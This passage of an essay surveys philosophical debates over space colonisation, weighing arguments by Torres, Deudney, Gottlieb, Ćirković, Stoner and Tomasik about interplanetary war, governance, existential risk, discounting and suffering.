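Torres reasons that people on distant worlds would grow apart in language and beliefs and eventually become different species. Some of these societies would be violent, which would give their neighbours a reason to strike first. Even peaceful societies would arm themselves, because they would find it hard to trust minds so unlike their own. On Earth, governments stop their citizens from killing one another. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes called such a power Leviathan and thought that people would live in permanent fear without it. Torres argues that no Leviathan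 could police the cosmos, because messages and armies would take too long to arrive.

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney reaches a similar verdict about the solar system alone. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, summarises the six ways in which Deudney thinks expansion could lead to catastrophe:

- It would create new causes of war and new places to fight.
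- It would make asteroids easier to use as weapons, the problem that worried Sagan and Ostro.
- It would weaken the limits that people on Earth place on dangerous technologies.
- It would make totalitarian rule more likely.
- It would produce new species and cultures with little in common.
- It would bring inventions whose dangers nobody can yet foresee.

Gottlieb takes the first and fifth points seriously but doubts the third. Deudney's example is superintelligence, and Gottlieb replies that settlers would have no reason to be careless with it, since they would know that distance does not protect them. But AI companies on Earth are racing even though distance does not protect them either, and in the example with twelve worlds, one careless world could destroy all of them.

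Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, is less hostile to space settlement. He thinks it could allow more people to live good lives and help humanity survive, but he worries about whether anyone will set up a system for governing it in time. In one of his examples, as Gottlieb describes it, 10 billion people live on Earth much as they do now, 2 billion on Venus have chronic lung disease after a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and 500,000 on Mars have wasted muscles and radiation damage. Humanity survives, but settlement has caused illness on a scale that would otherwise have been impossible.

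In the case where most of the danger is local, settling a second world would lower the total risk unless it added more than nine percentage points of shared risk per century, for instance through a war that destroyed both worlds. In the case where most of the danger is already shared, an added 0.9 points would cancel the whole benefit. People who expect AI to dominate the risk therefore have more reason than others to worry about wars between planets.

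### Whether distance leads to war

Ćirković answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018). He accuses Torres of treating Mars, other stars and other galaxies as one case. He argues that communication delays of minutes or hours within the solar system are trivial, and that delays of years between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live longer. He says only delays of thousands of years or more would have the effects Torres describes.

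History suggests that distance can weaken loyalty without causing hatred. Letters between Britain and its Australian colonies took months for most of the nineteenth century, and the colonists showed no wish to attack London. The American colonists did fight, but for independence, and Britain had to send an army across an ocean to oppose them. Rendall observes that Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war because they have so little to do with each other. Most wars are between neighbours, who have something to fight over and can reach each other. Settlers on Mars could follow the same news as people on Earth and send students to study there, so the two groups would probably take many generations to become strangers.

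Ćirković's second reply is that war between stars would hardly be worth fighting. An attacker would have to send an expedition across light years, while the defenders could prepare for decades and destroy anything worth stealing before the expedition arrived. Anyone who wanted raw materials could take them from billions of undefended stars. He also calculates that the weapon Torres imagines, which could scatter the stars of the Milky Way, would need the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns, and would then take tens of millions of years to work.

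He is less convincing when he argues that humanity's distant descendants would be peaceful. He traces aggression to natural selection and expects beings that no longer reproduce biologically to lose it. Yet later in the same paper he argues that a species devoted to building spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. That competition would also be a form of natural selection, and it would favour whoever expands fastest.

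His case for defence is also much stronger between stars than between planets. Mars is close enough to attack, and its habitats would be fragile. Deudney, whom Rendall quotes, compares the future solar system to the scattered islands of Polynesia, but "with hydrogen bombs". He thinks giant lasers might one day hit targets across the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth, though he accepts that the outer solar system's distances would prevent this there.

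Two planets that could destroy each other would not necessarily have reason to strike first, though some critics think a first strike would be inevitable because neither could be sure what weapons the other had built. A government that cares only about surviving gains by striking first only if waiting is more likely to destroy it than retaliation is. A missile from Earth would take months to reach Mars, so settlers who saw it coming would have time to launch their own. This makes a surprise attack harder between planets than between countries on Earth. Other worlds might also punish the attacker. This reasoning fails for weapons that arrive without warning, such as lasers, or that the victim cannot trace, such as an infected traveller. It also fails while one side is too weak to retaliate, as the first settlements would be.

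### Whether peace would need a world government

Gottlieb reports Kevin Kohler's estimate, based on the Roman, Mongol, British and Russian empires, that a government can hold together if messages take no more than about three months to arrive and an army no more than about six. Mars falls within these limits, although waiting for a launch window could delay an army well beyond six months. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, far outside them. A common government is therefore just about possible within the solar system, where a war would be easiest to fight, but not between stars.

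Ćirković finds such a government repugnant. If diversity leads to war, he argues, then rulers would have to suppress it on Earth too, because technology will let people remake their bodies and minds whether or not they settle space. He blames the worst crimes in history on attempts to impose uniformity. This is a strong objection to a government that would decide how people may live, but a weak one to a treaty on a few technologies, such as mirror bacteria or superintelligence. Countries have avoided nuclear war since 1945 without a world government, through deterrence, treaties, inspections and some luck.

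The example with twelve worlds also supports a limited treaty of this kind. Inspectors could travel to Mars, but their reports from another star would arrive years too late to be useful. Rules against a shared disaster would therefore have to be reliable before people left the solar system, which is a good reason to delay interstellar travel even if one rejects Torres's wider argument.

Ćirković answers calls to delay space settlement by arguing that humanity will certainly die out if it stays on Earth. That is true only on very long timescales, and perhaps not even then. The brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years if nobody intervenes. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) describes how a future civilisation might keep the planet habitable for 9.1 quadrillion years by blocking the Sun with a vast shade and lighting Earth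 with fusion power from the giant planets. The scheme is wildly speculative and would need a great deal of industry in space, as would moving humanity to another star. A delay of a few centuries makes no difference to either.

### Whether people may settle Mars, or must

The philosopher Ian Stoner argued in 2017 that people ought not to settle Mars. His main premise is that scientists may damage an object of scientific interest only if this does not threaten what makes it valuable and they have no adequate alternative. Settlers would contaminate Mars, and he finds no reason strong enough to justify that. He considers human survival as a reason but thinks a Mars colony would protect against few threats. The colony would survive an asteroid strike on Earth like the one that killed the dinosaurs, but he thinks people on Earth would too, because they could keep warm.

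Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, uses a thought experiment to defend settling Mars. Archaeologists discover a pyramid containing a vial of liquid that offers the best hope of curing cancer, but they can reach it only by destroying the pyramid. Gottlieb thinks this would be permissible even if the chance of getting the vial out were only 30%, which is his cautious estimate of the chance that a Mars colony would succeed. Since human extinction would be far worse than cancer, he concludes that settling Mars is permissible too.

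The comparison makes settling Mars look better than it should, because cancer already kills millions of people every year, while a settlement saves humanity only if everyone on Earth dies. If the chance of that is 1%, the 30% becomes 0.3%. Gottlieb can reply that the stakes are high enough for even 0.3% to justify settlement, and this seems right if the only objection is a rule about protecting rocks for science. But he has shown at most that people *may* settle Mars. He accepts that a duty to do so would need further argument, including a full comparison with cheaper ways of preventing extinction.

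The case for settlement would also need to answer people who care less about the future. In his paper on discounting, Gottlieb calculates that at a discount rate of 5% a year, well-being a century from now counts for only 0.76% as much as the same amount today. If a settlement took a hundred years to become ready, its benefits would shrink by a factor of about 130. At 0.1% a year, the rate the British government's Stern review of climate change used to allow for the chance of extinction, the benefits would keep 90% of their value.

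Gottlieb thinks it is almost certainly wrong to discount lives merely because they come later. That reasoning could justify a death from cancer today for the sake of an extra helping of dessert for Cleopatra. Yet respondents in one survey would have given up 45 lives a century from now to save one today, though a study that asked the question differently found a ratio of only about three to one. Thorstad's model gives a better reason to discount, which is that future people may never exist. At a risk of 20% a century, people who would live ten centuries from now have only an 11% chance of existing. The higher someone thinks the risk of extinction is, the more reason they have to discount distant benefits.

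Gottlieb's own worry is that the settlements most likely to be built are bad ones, because democracies tend to leave long projects to the next generation. Governments might rush to build a settlement after discovering an asteroid three years from impact. A dictatorship might build one because it plans to rule forever and can force its people to pay.

### Whether expansion would multiply suffering

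Some writers worry more about what would happen if humanity survived. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, expects space settlement to increase total suffering, for example by spreading wild animals to new planets, where many would starve or be eaten. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* argues more generally that a future in space could contain vastly more minds than have ever existed, so if it went badly, suffering would increase enormously.

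In *The nutshell kings*, Ćirković dismisses such concerns because he thinks they rest on negative utilitarianism, a minority view in ethics that gives priority to reducing suffering. But people who give happiness and suffering equal weight still have to ask which a settled galaxy would contain more of. Gottlieb splits this into two questions: how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering, and how much of each the future is likely to hold. He is fairly hopeful about the second, because much of today's suffering is a by-product of people getting something else they want, which better technology could supply without the harm. His example is meat. Raising cattle on Mars would be impractical, so settlers would have a strong reason to perfect meat grown from cells.

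Even Tomasik does not try to stop others from going to space, because so many people care about it. He recommends working to make a future in space good rather than to ensure it happens. This would be fairly easy in a small town on Mars, since the settlers would choose every animal they brought. It would be much harder if their descendants gave the planet a breathable atmosphere and released wildlife across it.
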